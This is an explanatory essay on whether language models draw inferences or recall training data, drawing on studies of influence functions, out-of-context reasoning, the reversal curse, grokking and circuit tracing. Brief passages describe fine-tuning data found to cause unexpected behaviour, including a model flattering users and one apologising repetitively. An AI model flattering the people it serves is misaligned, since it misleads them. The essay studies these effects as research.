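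influence of d on a ≈ gₐᵀ H⁻¹ g_d

The gradient g_d lists how quickly the log probability of the document rises as each parameter increases, and gₐ lists the same for the answer. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the training loss curves around the model's current parameters. Multiplying g_d by the inverse of H estimates how the document moves the parameters, with smaller movements where the loss curves more sharply. A document has a large positive influence if the parameter changes that make it more probable also make the answer more probable.

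A model with a single parameter might have g_d = 3, H = 6 and gₐ = 2. A small extra weight ε on the document moves the parameter by 3/6 × ε = 0.5ε, which raises the log probability of the answer by 2 × 0.5ε = ε. For a model with 7 billion parameters, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The method also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is not quite true of large models.

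Ruis, Mozes and colleagues applied the method in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). For two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger, but almost never for the mathematical questions. The documents that influenced the mathematical answers tended to show a procedure, for instance as a formula or a piece of code. A document that influenced the answer to one question about slopes also tended to influence the answers to others with different numbers.

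This is good evidence that the mathematical answers were not copied. It does not rule out imitation of a procedure, but applying a learned procedure correctly to new numbers is inference in the looser sense. However, the sample was a small part of the pretraining data, and the questions were easy. Facts scattered across several documents are a harder case because no single document contains the answer or the whole argument.

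Influence scores are estimates, so it helps to train models on a procedure and test whether it improves their work on other kinds of problems. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on worked solutions to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The solutions included dead ends and checks. After this training, Qwen3-14B improved from 77.8% to 91.5% on a set of mathematics problems and from 44.1% to 53.0% on graduate-level science questions. Countdown contains no science, so the model cannot have learned the science answers from it. It may have learned to check its work and backtrack, or the training may have brought out habits it already had. Weaker models gained little and mainly produced longer answers, as if they had imitated only the style of the solutions.

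Models do not always transfer procedures so well. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters to find the shortest time needed to finish a set of tasks, some of which could overlap. The researchers presented the same problems as code, graphs or plain English. Models trained on code or graphs did well on new problems in that form but mostly failed to use the procedure in English. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 78.2% in English after training first on graphs and then on English, compared with 69.8% after the same amount of training on English alone. So the model had learned something from the graphs that it could use in English, but only after it had also trained on English problems.

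## Can a model draw conclusions from facts scattered through its training data?

Suppose one training document says that a bridge opened in 1890, another says that a railway station opened ten years after the bridge, and a user asks when the station opened. If the model writes out both facts and then adds ten, it is reasoning about text in its context. If it immediately answers "1900", it must have combined the facts inside the network, either at that moment or earlier, during training. Owain Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, calls this out-of-context reasoning. The model reaches a conclusion that requires some reasoning, but that reasoning does not appear in its context.

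Asking a model to combine facts scattered through its training data comes close to a direct test of inference. The conclusion is not in the training data, so the model cannot copy it, and the evidence is not in the prompt. The model also writes no steps, so it cannot succeed by imitating the look of a worked argument. Researchers usually supply the evidence themselves by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on examples they choose. They use invented names so that earlier training data does not give away the answer. Even if the model answers correctly, it may not have responded to what makes the evidence support that answer.

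### Naming a city from its distances

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (*Connecting the Dots*, 2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between known cities and a place called "City 50337". One example put it 16,900 km from Sydney. The code stood for Paris, and four other codes stood for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, and the researchers added random errors of up to 200 km to the distances. No example named the hidden city or its country.

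A single distance only places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A distance from a second city narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a distance from a third usually shows which point is correct. The 5,000 or so examples for each code therefore identify the city only in combination.

When the researchers asked which city a code stood for, the fine-tuned models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. The researchers also asked which of five dishes people commonly eat there. The four wrong dishes came from neighbouring countries. The models gave the right dish a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. Since the fine-tuning examples did not mention food, the models must have combined the location with information about the country from earlier training.

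Paris is famous, so a model might answer "Paris" whatever the code. For open questions, the researchers therefore used as a baseline how often a model gave the right answer for one code when asked about a randomly chosen code. A model that ignored the code but always named one of the five cities would score 20%. For multiple-choice questions, the baseline was the same model before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models beat both baselines.

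Treutlein and colleagues built five tasks in all:

| Task | What a training example shows | What the model has to work out | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distance or direction between a coded city and a known one | Which city the code stands for | Right name 56% of the time |
| Functions | One input and output of a function with a random name | The function's definition | Could define most of 19 simple functions, but struggled with ones like 3x + 2 |
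| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs of one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions are in use | Above the baseline, but poor |
| Coins | The outcome of one flip | The coin's bias | Above the baseline on the direction of the bias, but could not tell biased coins from fair ones |
| Parity | Whether a sum of hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | The value of each hidden variable | 80% probability on the right value |

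Parity is hard because each example constrains several variables together without determining any one of them. For example, if W + X + Y + Z is odd and V + X + Y + Z is even, then V and W must differ.

The coin experiment shows how much evidence a model can combine. It takes at least 122 flips to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time with 90% accuracy. When asked directly, all the models favoured 80%, so a single model's answer would often have been wrong. But the models trained on 80% coins favoured it more strongly, and this difference was enough to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models correctly.

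The researchers also put up to 200 of the training examples into the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5 model and asked for an immediate answer. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task and essentially failed on the cities, coins and parity problems. They conclude that the fine-tuned models had probably learned the hidden values during fine-tuning, rather than recalling examples and combining them when questioned. If so, the models made the inference before anyone asked a question, as may also have happened with a stored answer about two towns.

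Performance was unreliable. In the mixture task, the models predicted outputs almost perfectly but often could not identify the functions behind them, so a model that had learned to predict the data could not always state the conclusion. Results also varied between runs and with the wording of the questions. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted. In three of those, it was no better at the training task itself, which suggests that it was better at drawing the conclusion.

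### Had pretraining already linked the pieces?

GPT-3.5 must already have had an internal representation of Paris, linked to France, French food and rough distances from other cities. Fine-tuning then only had to link "City 50337" to that representation. Each example would slightly strengthen the code's link to whatever helped predict the distances, and the representation of Paris helped most. The model could then answer questions about the code as it would about Paris. Some readers of the experiment therefore think "reasoning" is too strong a word for this process.

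This account is plausible, but it describes an inference more than it shows that there wasn't one. Training connected the code to Paris rather than Madrid because Paris fitted the distances better. The researchers also gave the cities new codes in every run, so the right answers depended on the evidence in that run.

The objection does limit what the experiment shows. The models chose among cities they already knew and did not have to form a new concept. They also learned functions with unusual constants, such as x + 883, but addition and the number 883 were already familiar to them.

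### Facts that models cannot reverse

Models have failed at a problem that looks much easier. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. Given the parents it had named, it could name the child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. The researchers warn that OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about individuals, which would make it look worse than it was.

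Testing with invented people avoids that problem. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes a test from the same research in which a model learned sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When the researchers then gave the model the description, it was no more likely to produce the right name than random words. Training on that sentence rewards the model for predicting the film from the name, but not for predicting the name from the film.

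The problem persists in recent experiments with ordinary training. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained a small network on 39,800 of the 40,000 possible statements about 1,000 entities. The 200 they left out were reversed versions of facts in the training data. The network had ample evidence that every relation could be reversed, but it still scored close to 0% on the missing 200. So did Gemma 3, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, on three similar sets of statements.

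Accuracy rose when the researchers hid words in the training statements and had the models fill them in. A version of this method reached 99.5% on the 200 facts, 45% on fictional celebrities and 16.7% on comparisons between nonsense words. Accuracy fell back to 0% when they never hid the entity that answered the reversed question. Measurements inside the networks suggested that the successful models had stored each fact twice, once in each direction, with no simple link between the two. A model that answers the reversed question correctly may therefore not have derived the answer from the original fact.

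A small change to the data can also help, even if it adds no information. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" to statements about who is whose husband in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. A model with 1 billion parameters then answered up to 50% of reversed questions correctly, up from almost none. The added sentences contain no evidence about marriages, so the original statements already held sufficient evidence, and the additions changed how training stored it.

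The reversal curse is mainly a failure to use facts that a model has learned in training. Coda-Forno and colleagues note that language models generalise much more flexibly from information in the prompt. A model may therefore be able to reverse a statement in its prompt but unable to recall the beginning of a statement from training when given the end. People have a milder version of this difficulty, for instance when they try to recite the alphabet backwards.

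A model should not reverse every statement it learns, because "all robins are birds" does not imply "all birds are robins." *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names is a fair test only if the original fact implies the reversed one. A model that reversed every sentence would pass many of these tests but also draw many false conclusions.

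The results from 2026 come from small models and do not show how often the largest current ones fail. The famous question is no longer a good way to find out, because papers about the problem, such as the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), print it together with the names.

### Two-hop questions

Evans illustrates out-of-context reasoning with a two-hop question, which requires two facts in sequence: who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born? Swift was born in 1989, and Camilo José Cela won the prize that year. If a model names Cela immediately, it has presumably combined the two facts internally. Evans admits that researchers often cannot be sure that a model did not memorise an answer, so they look for questions, like this one, that nobody is likely to have asked before.

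Some early studies found signs of such reasoning inside models, while others found that models often failed to combine facts they knew separately. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* gives an example in which a model failed even with the facts in the prompt. The prompt names the fathers of six people, including John as the father of Paul and Paul as the father of Ben, and asks for John's grandchild. The model gave Ben a probability of 0.33, and two people from unrelated families 0.32 and 0.31. It had apparently worked out which names could be grandchildren, but not which one was John's grandchild.

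Success seems to depend on how a model learned the facts. GPT-3.5 did fairly well on the question about food in City 50337, where the location was new but the facts about French food were old and well connected. When a model has learned both facts separately in fine-tuning, the term they share causes trouble. In "Alice's husband is Bob" and "Bob's employer is Acme", Bob is first an answer and then the subject of a question, and the model may not connect the two roles. Ma and colleagues took their sentences about names from earlier work on this problem, where similar sentences had enabled models to answer two-hop questions after training only on the single facts.

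Failures from 2023 and 2024 are also a poor guide to current models. Evans calls Ryan Greenblatt's recent posts on multi-hop reasoning a notable update on the earlier work.

### One mechanism for true and false conclusions

*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) finds that the same kind of learning produces both sound and unsound conclusions. The researchers fine-tuned five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts about people with invented names. The facts included the city where each person lived, but the language spoken by only a fifth of them. The researchers then asked the models which language each of the others spoke. If everyone in Paris whose language was in the training data speaks French, the model should conclude that Raul, who also lives in Paris, speaks French.

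In four other versions, the pairing was arbitrary. The researchers matched cities with the wrong languages, countries with programming languages, professions with colours, and sports with kinds of music. They ranked ten candidate answers by the probability that the model gave them and recorded the position of the one that fitted the pairing, with 0 for the top position:

| Model | City and real language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
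|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Five of the ten candidates were of the right kind, such as languages. A model that picked out those five but guessed among them would average 2.0. In the arbitrary versions, 17 of the 20 results are better than that, a few only narrowly. The models did best with real languages, probably because they had already learned the same pairings in pretraining. But they also learned to conclude that someone "codes in Java" because of where that person lives. Huang and colleagues call these conclusions hallucinations, a term also used for invented citations ("Are invented facts and citations guesses from evidence?").

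Their mathematical explanation concerns a very small transformer that has to complete a table of facts. A simplified version needs only two people:

| | Lives in France | Codes in Java |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

Training does not state x. Huang and colleagues show that when the network stores its knowledge as the product of two matrices, training favours solutions with a small nuclear norm. This is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure the strength of the separate patterns it contains. For the table above, with x between 0 and 1,

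nuclear norm = √(4 + (1 − x)²)

The norm is about 2.24 at x = 0, falls to 2 at x = 1, and rises again for larger x. Training therefore favours x = 1, where Raul's row is the same as Ann's and one pattern describes both. If the network stores the product as a single matrix, training instead favours a small sum of squares, here 3 + x². That is smallest at x = 0, so the network draws no conclusion about Raul. In the researchers' experiments, only the network with two matrices learned to draw such conclusions.

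This calculation does not depend on what the columns mean. If the second column were "speaks French", x would still be 1. A mechanism that only registers which facts occur together would therefore give the correct answers for real languages, and it would also produce the conclusion about Java. So the experiment is strong evidence that success alone does not show sensitivity to support. The models could answer correctly about real languages without grasping why living in Paris is a reason to expect French.

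"Hallucination" is a little too harsh a word, however. The researchers found that four examples for each pairing could be enough to produce it. If twenty people, four in each of five countries, each picked one of five programming languages at random, the chance that everyone would match their compatriots is about one in 30 billion. A careful statistician would not dismiss such a pattern as chance, and might well predict Java for Raul. The models' predictions had real statistical support in the training data, but the models showed no sensitivity to whether there was a reason for the pattern.

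The researchers could test this by adding documents in which a lottery assigned one programming language to each country's current staff, and newcomers choose their own. A model that uses the pattern as evidence should then stop predicting Java for a newcomer in France, while one that only associates France with Java should keep predicting it.

### Old bird names and a nineteenth-century voice

Training data also contain clues about who wrote them and when. In December 2025 Betley and colleagues reported what they call weird generalisation. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) describes one of their results, in which a model fine-tuned to give nineteenth-century bird names began to act as if it were from that century in general.

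This could be an inference about the source of the text. Suppose that before fine-tuning the odds are 1 to 10,000 that the text comes from a nineteenth-century writer, and that each outdated name is ten times as likely from such a writer as from a modern one. If the names count as independent evidence, five of them raise the odds to 10 to 1 in favor. A modern writer who is out of date only about birds would fit the examples just as well, as "grue" fits the emeralds, but such writers are rare, so inferring an old source would be a reasonable abduction.

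On another reading, the model is imitating old books. Its training data includes many of them, and in those books outdated bird names appear alongside steam engines and formal manners. Fine-tuning the model to produce the bird names also makes the other features of those books more likely in its output.

These readings overlap. If a voice gains weight to the extent that it predicts the data, it is updated much as Bayes' rule updates a hypothesis. But the readings differ when someone asks the model what year it is. A person who finds an old list of birds in an attic concludes that the list is old, but still knows today's date. The bird names are evidence about their author, not about the present, so a model that places itself in the nineteenth century has gone beyond inferring the source and is imitating it.

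Terry's own experiment counts against the idea that models have a general ability to infer sources. He fine-tuned one copy of a model to name favourite sports teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states, with about 100 examples each. He expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both copies changed their political answers, but in similar ways and without a clear slant. They may have just learned to state opinions, or become less coherent. The study was small and tested only one model, and a favourite team is weaker evidence of a person's politics than an outdated name is of the century a text comes from.

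Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, used an automated search to find datasets that change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. The search found 6,575 datasets of about 150 exchanges each, covering eight behaviours, including a nineteenth-century persona. One dataset of ordinary questions and answers, with no sign of distress, led a model to respond to criticism with repetitive apologies. Machine-learning researchers looked at 64 of the datasets and, in 63% of trials, correctly identified a behaviour that the dataset caused, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

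A reader can explain why old bird names point to an old author. If careful readers can't find anything in a dataset that points to its effect, the effect is less likely to be a conclusion that the data support. Predictable effects also carried over better to other models. Ye and colleagues used language models as auditors to guess each dataset's effect. When all the auditors could guess it, 84% of datasets produced the effect in all five other models tried, compared with 53% when none could. But the researchers searched for datasets with surprising effects, so these datasets show what can happen rather than what usually happens. Some effects also failed to reappear when they repeated the training, a problem Betley and colleagues had too.

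Other experiments suggest that how far a behaviour spreads depends on the model's existing personas. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models to adopt habits such as mentioning goblins, each under a fixed instruction like "You are a helpful assistant". A habit spread more widely when the instruction left the model close to its default persona. The researchers then used unrelated web text to train a model to respond under a "playful" instruction much as it did by default. When they later taught it to flatter users under that instruction, the gap between its flattery there and elsewhere was 5.6 points, compared with 26 without the earlier training. The flattery examples were the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference.

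The training method also affects how much of a wider persona a model learns from the same narrow examples. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found that the more strongly a model learned a behaviour in one domain, the more it showed that behaviour in others. This relationship was regular, and Qwen and Llama models shared it. But when the researchers fine-tuned only the later layers, models learned unsafe behaviour in the original domain and showed less of it elsewhere.

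These findings favour the familiar voice as an explanation of how far a behaviour spreads, but they do not rule out that the model infers something about the source. In the bird experiment, researchers could test between these explanations by keeping the outdated names but changing the questions to "What did people call this bird in 1840?" A modern author would give the same answers, so the names would no longer suggest an old one. If the model still behaved as if it lived in the nineteenth century, it would be following the voice rather than inferring an old author from the evidence.

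## What happens inside a network when it fills a gap?

Several explanations often fit a model's answers, as they did with the outdated bird names. Researchers can sometimes choose between them by examining the network's internal activity. In a few small networks they have worked out nearly the whole calculation, and in large ones they have traced parts of it. Some networks compute a missing answer by a general rule, some reach it through an intermediate step, and some assemble it from pieces of training examples.

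### A rule for sums the network never saw

Modular addition works like a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 100 + 50 makes 37, because 150 is 113 more than 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on about 30% of them. Each number was an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input indicated that 38 comes after 37. After long training, the networks correctly answered nearly all of the 8,900 or so sums left out of training.

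The researchers found that the network places the numbers around a circle. It represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point that has turned through the angle wa. Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number that sets the size of each step around the circle. The network then combines the two numbers using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

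sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

This turns adding numbers into adding angles. A full turn leads back to the same point, which has the same effect as subtracting 113. For each possible answer c, the network then computes a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine is never more than 1, and because 113 is prime, this one equals 1 only when c is the correct answer. But a single wave barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, the answer 29 to the sum 100 + 50 scores 0.998. The main network in the study adds up waves for five values of k, and these all peak together only at the correct answer. With equal weights, the scores for three possible answers to 100 + 50 are:

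| k | c = 37 (correct) | c = 38 | c = 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

To check that the network works this way, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five waves from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. When they erased the internal activity that carries the five waves, the loss rose to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 that guessing evenly among the 113 answers would give.

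So the network handles new sums by the same procedure as familiar ones, and its answer depends on both numbers in the right way. This is inference in the looser sense, and a stored table of the training sums can't explain it. But other networks that give the same answers may work differently. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier work found different circuits (sets of parts that together carry out a task) when researchers changed the training settings.

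### From memorising to computing

Nanda and colleagues' network got all its training sums right early on, while it still failed on most of the sums held out of training. Its accuracy on the held-out sums jumped to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call such a late jump grokking.

The change inside the network was more gradual. Up to about pass 1,400, it memorised the training sums and did not use the five waves. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it relied on the waves more and more, even for sums it had already memorised, but its performance on held-out sums hardly improved. That performance jumped between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when the general procedure was already in place and the network lost its memorised answers.

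The network lost the memorised answers because of weight decay, a part of the training procedure that steadily shrinks the parameters. The waves fit the training sums with smaller parameters than a set of memorised answers does. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks did not grok. The training sums alone did not determine the result, since the memorising network at pass 1,400 fitted them too. This resembles the case of the line and the copier, except that here a single network was first like the copier and then like the line.

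The shape of a learning curve is weak evidence of such a change unless researchers also examine the network's internals. Jian and Manning (2026) tracked the language model GPT-2 as it learned classes of English verbs, such as "give" and "sell" in one class and "go" and "walk" in another. Its predictions began to differ between classes about 50 training steps before they began to differ within a class. Jian and Manning concluded that the model learns the abstract class first and how individual verbs behave later.

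Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, produced the same order with a learner that has no classes. It keeps a separate count of the words that follow each verb and never passes information from one verb to another. Its estimate of the probability of a word after a verb is

(times the word has followed the verb + k) / (n + kV)

where n is the number of words it has seen after that verb, V is the size of the vocabulary, here 1,000, and k controls how strongly the learner resists new evidence. After it has seen a single word, its estimate for that word is 9.2% if k = 0.01, but only 0.2% if k = 1. With k at 0.1 or less, differences between individual verbs appeared first in at least 98% of runs. With k = 1, differences between classes appeared first in 70%.

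The reason is that Jian and Manning measured the two kinds of difference differently. Verbs pass the class test as soon as they are consistently more similar within a class than across classes, however slightly, but they pass the test for individual differences only when those differences exceed a fixed size. A learner that changes its estimates slowly therefore tends to pass the class test first. As Houghton and Kapatsinski acknowledge, GPT-2 may still learn abstractions first, but the order in which verbs pass the tests can't establish that. In modular addition, too, the best evidence for a rule comes from removing the waves, and the late jump in accuracy is weaker evidence.

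### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from their company, Anthropic. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". It could have repeated a similar sentence from its training data, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin.

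A language model's neurons are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a stand-in for part of the model, made of 30 million "features" that are easier to label. One group of features responds to Texas, for example, and another to capitals. The researchers then traced how the features affected one another. The features for Dallas activated those for Texas, which joined the features for capitals in promoting the answer "Austin".

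Because the stand-in only approximates the model, the researchers tested this path in the model itself. Weakening the features for Dallas reduced the activity of those for Texas but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. When they weakened the features for capitals, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

In the most telling experiment, the researchers replaced the middle step by suppressing the features for Texas and switching on those for California, which they had identified using a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. A memorised link straight from Dallas to Austin would not produce that answer. The answer depended on the state that connects the two facts, much as the answer about the towns should depend on B.

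But the researchers also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin, alongside the route through Texas. Recall and inference can apparently contribute to the same word, so some answers may not be entirely one or the other.

The same study describes a case of planning. The researchers asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and it wrote a second line that ended with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before it began the second line. Altering them at that point changed how the line was likely to end, but altering them later had no effect. A model trained to predict one token at a time can therefore prepare a word several tokens ahead, though the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

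Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases to present. Their results are good evidence that a language model can take internal steps, but they don't show how often it does.

### Why one network could compare facts but not chain them

Models often fail at two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, even when they know both. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) found one reason by training transformers from scratch on 40,000 simple facts about 2,000 invented entities. The facts were of the kind "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", which together imply that Barack's wife was born in 1964.

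The training data contained all the simple facts and many of the conclusions that follow from 95% of them, but no conclusions from the other 5%. The researchers then tested the network on new conclusions from each group. After 14,000 training steps, it had memorised its training data but got at most 9.2% of the new conclusions from the larger group right. After roughly 50 times as much training, it got almost all of these right. On the smaller group, its accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

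The network's structure explains the difference. A transformer processes its input in successive layers. In this one, the lower layers found Michelle from "Barack" and "wife", and the upper layers then looked up the year Michelle was born. The upper layers need their own copy of her birth year to do this. Training gives them a copy of a fact only if some training example used that fact as its second step, and no example used a fact from the smaller group that way. The network could still give Michelle's birth year when asked directly, because the lower layers had the fact.

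Wang and colleagues also had a network compare two people's ages. It looked up both ages at the same time in its lower layers and compared them in its upper ones, so it needed to store each fact only once. This network drew correct conclusions even from held-out facts. A network that fails to chain two facts may therefore have the rule for doing so but be unable to retrieve one of the facts at the right moment. When the researchers made layers share parameters, so that the upper ones could use what the lower ones had stored, the fact-chaining network did better on the held-out chains.

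Storage requirements also help explain the grokking. In one run, the training data contained 7.2 conclusions for every simple fact in the larger group. Memorising everything means storing about 314,000 items, while chaining facts requires at most two copies of each simple fact, or 80,000 items. Weight decay favours the solution that stores less, and the network switched to it sooner when the ratio of conclusions to facts was higher. Adding more data at the same ratio did not speed up the switch.

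Wang and colleagues thought that the network mostly memorised conclusions before it grokked. But *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), which studies transformers that share parameters between layers, reports that on familiar kinds of data a network follows the same reasoning path before grokking as after it. On this view, grokking fits memorised facts into an existing structure. The two studies used different architectures, so both could be right.

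In their hardest test, Wang and colleagues left some people's ages out of the training data and gave only comparisons between them and people whose ages were known. To compare two people without stated ages, the network had to connect them through others. It was right 99.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The researchers examined the inside of the network and found that it had worked out most of the missing ages before it was asked about them, even though nothing in the training directly rewarded it for doing so.

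### A single vector

The experiment with City 50337 seemed to require a more elaborate inference, since the model had to combine thousands of distances and then answer questions about food. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) proposes a simple mechanism for many results of this kind. According to that paper, fine-tuning in effect adds the same list of numbers to the network's internal activity each time:

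new activity = old activity + v

Researchers call v a steering vector because it pushes the model towards some concept. They could also produce the wider effects by training such a vector directly, without changing the model's own parameters.

A vector that pushed the model towards Paris would improve its predictions for every distance from City 50337 and also make it more likely to mention French dishes. A model that learns five coded cities at once would still need something more, because a single vector added everywhere could not distinguish between the codes.

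This explanation makes the process less mysterious, but the distances still determine which vector training produces. The explanation does predict that fine-tuning will affect answers on unrelated subjects. If fine-tuning on old bird names adds a vector for a nineteenth-century voice, that vector will affect every answer, including what the model says when asked what year it is.

### Pictures made from patches

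Image generators are the clearest case of new output without a general rule. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and it makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) starts from the puzzle that a model that learned this task perfectly could only reproduce its training pictures.

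At each step, a perfect model would compare the noisy picture with every training picture and estimate which one it came from. Each training picture then pulls the noisy one towards itself with a weight proportional to

exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is its distance from the noisy picture, after an adjustment for brightness, and σ² is the amount of noise. Suppose the squared distances to two training pictures are 10 and 12. When σ² is 1, the nearer picture has 2.7 times the weight of the other. If σ² falls to 0.1 and the distances stay the same, it has about 22,000 times the weight. The noisy picture also moves closer to whichever training picture is winning, which strengthens the pull further, until it becomes a copy.

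Real models avoid this because they can't carry out the calculation perfectly. Kamb and Ganguli study convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over a picture. Such a network computes the change to each pixel from only the area around it, and it treats a pattern in much the same way wherever the pattern appears. One corner of the picture can therefore move towards a piece of one training picture while another corner moves towards a piece of a different one. If 16 regions could each follow any of 1,000 training pictures, there would be 10^48 combinations, though the real number is smaller because neighbouring patches have to fit together.

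The theory predicts individual pictures, so it is unusually easy to test. Kamb and Ganguli adjusted one setting, the size of the area that the network uses over time, and then compared their predictions with the output of trained networks that started from the same noise. On four collections of small images, including handwritten digits and faces, the typical agreement was 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. The theory also explains why image generators sometimes draw the wrong number of limbs. Late in the process, the network fits a patch of arm only to its immediate surroundings, regardless of how many arms the person already has.

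This is recombination, and it shows how original an output can be without any inference about what it depicts. Something like inference does happen on a smaller scale, since each patch moves towards the training patches that best fit the evidence in its own area. But no step in the process checks whether the whole picture makes sense.

The result extends only partly to more powerful generators. Many of them use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect each other. For networks with attention, the typical agreement on one collection fell to 0.77. Kamb and Ganguli think attention helps turn a mosaic of patches into coherent objects. It is not yet known how it does so, and the remaining difference could come from better recombination or from something more like a rule.

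Networks that learn the rules of small invented worlds can also fill a gap with the result of a similar case. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) tested networks on actions whose results were left out of training but could be worked out from general rules, such as one action undoing another. When networks trained to predict the next state got these results wrong, 64% of their wrong answers were the result of a different action from the same starting point. The figure was 58% for transformers and 90% for LSTMs, an older type of network. For networks trained on a task that required combining actions, it was 36%. These are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often the networks failed.

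### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs falling objects:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law. They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

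The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict forces. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. They ran the search on five samples, each containing many solar systems, and got five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not contain the distance. For a comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law in every sample.

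The model probably didn't use any of these strange formulas. A search program will return some formula even when the predictions follow no simple one, so the safest conclusion is that the forces the model predicted did not all follow one law. Vafa and colleagues think it had learned rules of thumb that work for particular tasks.

*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, describes such an experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan, one of Vafa's co-authors. The article dates the experiment to July 2026 and reports a different wrong law for each planetary system. Its description matches the July 2025 paper so closely that the experiment is probably the same one, but in that paper each law applied to a sample of many systems.

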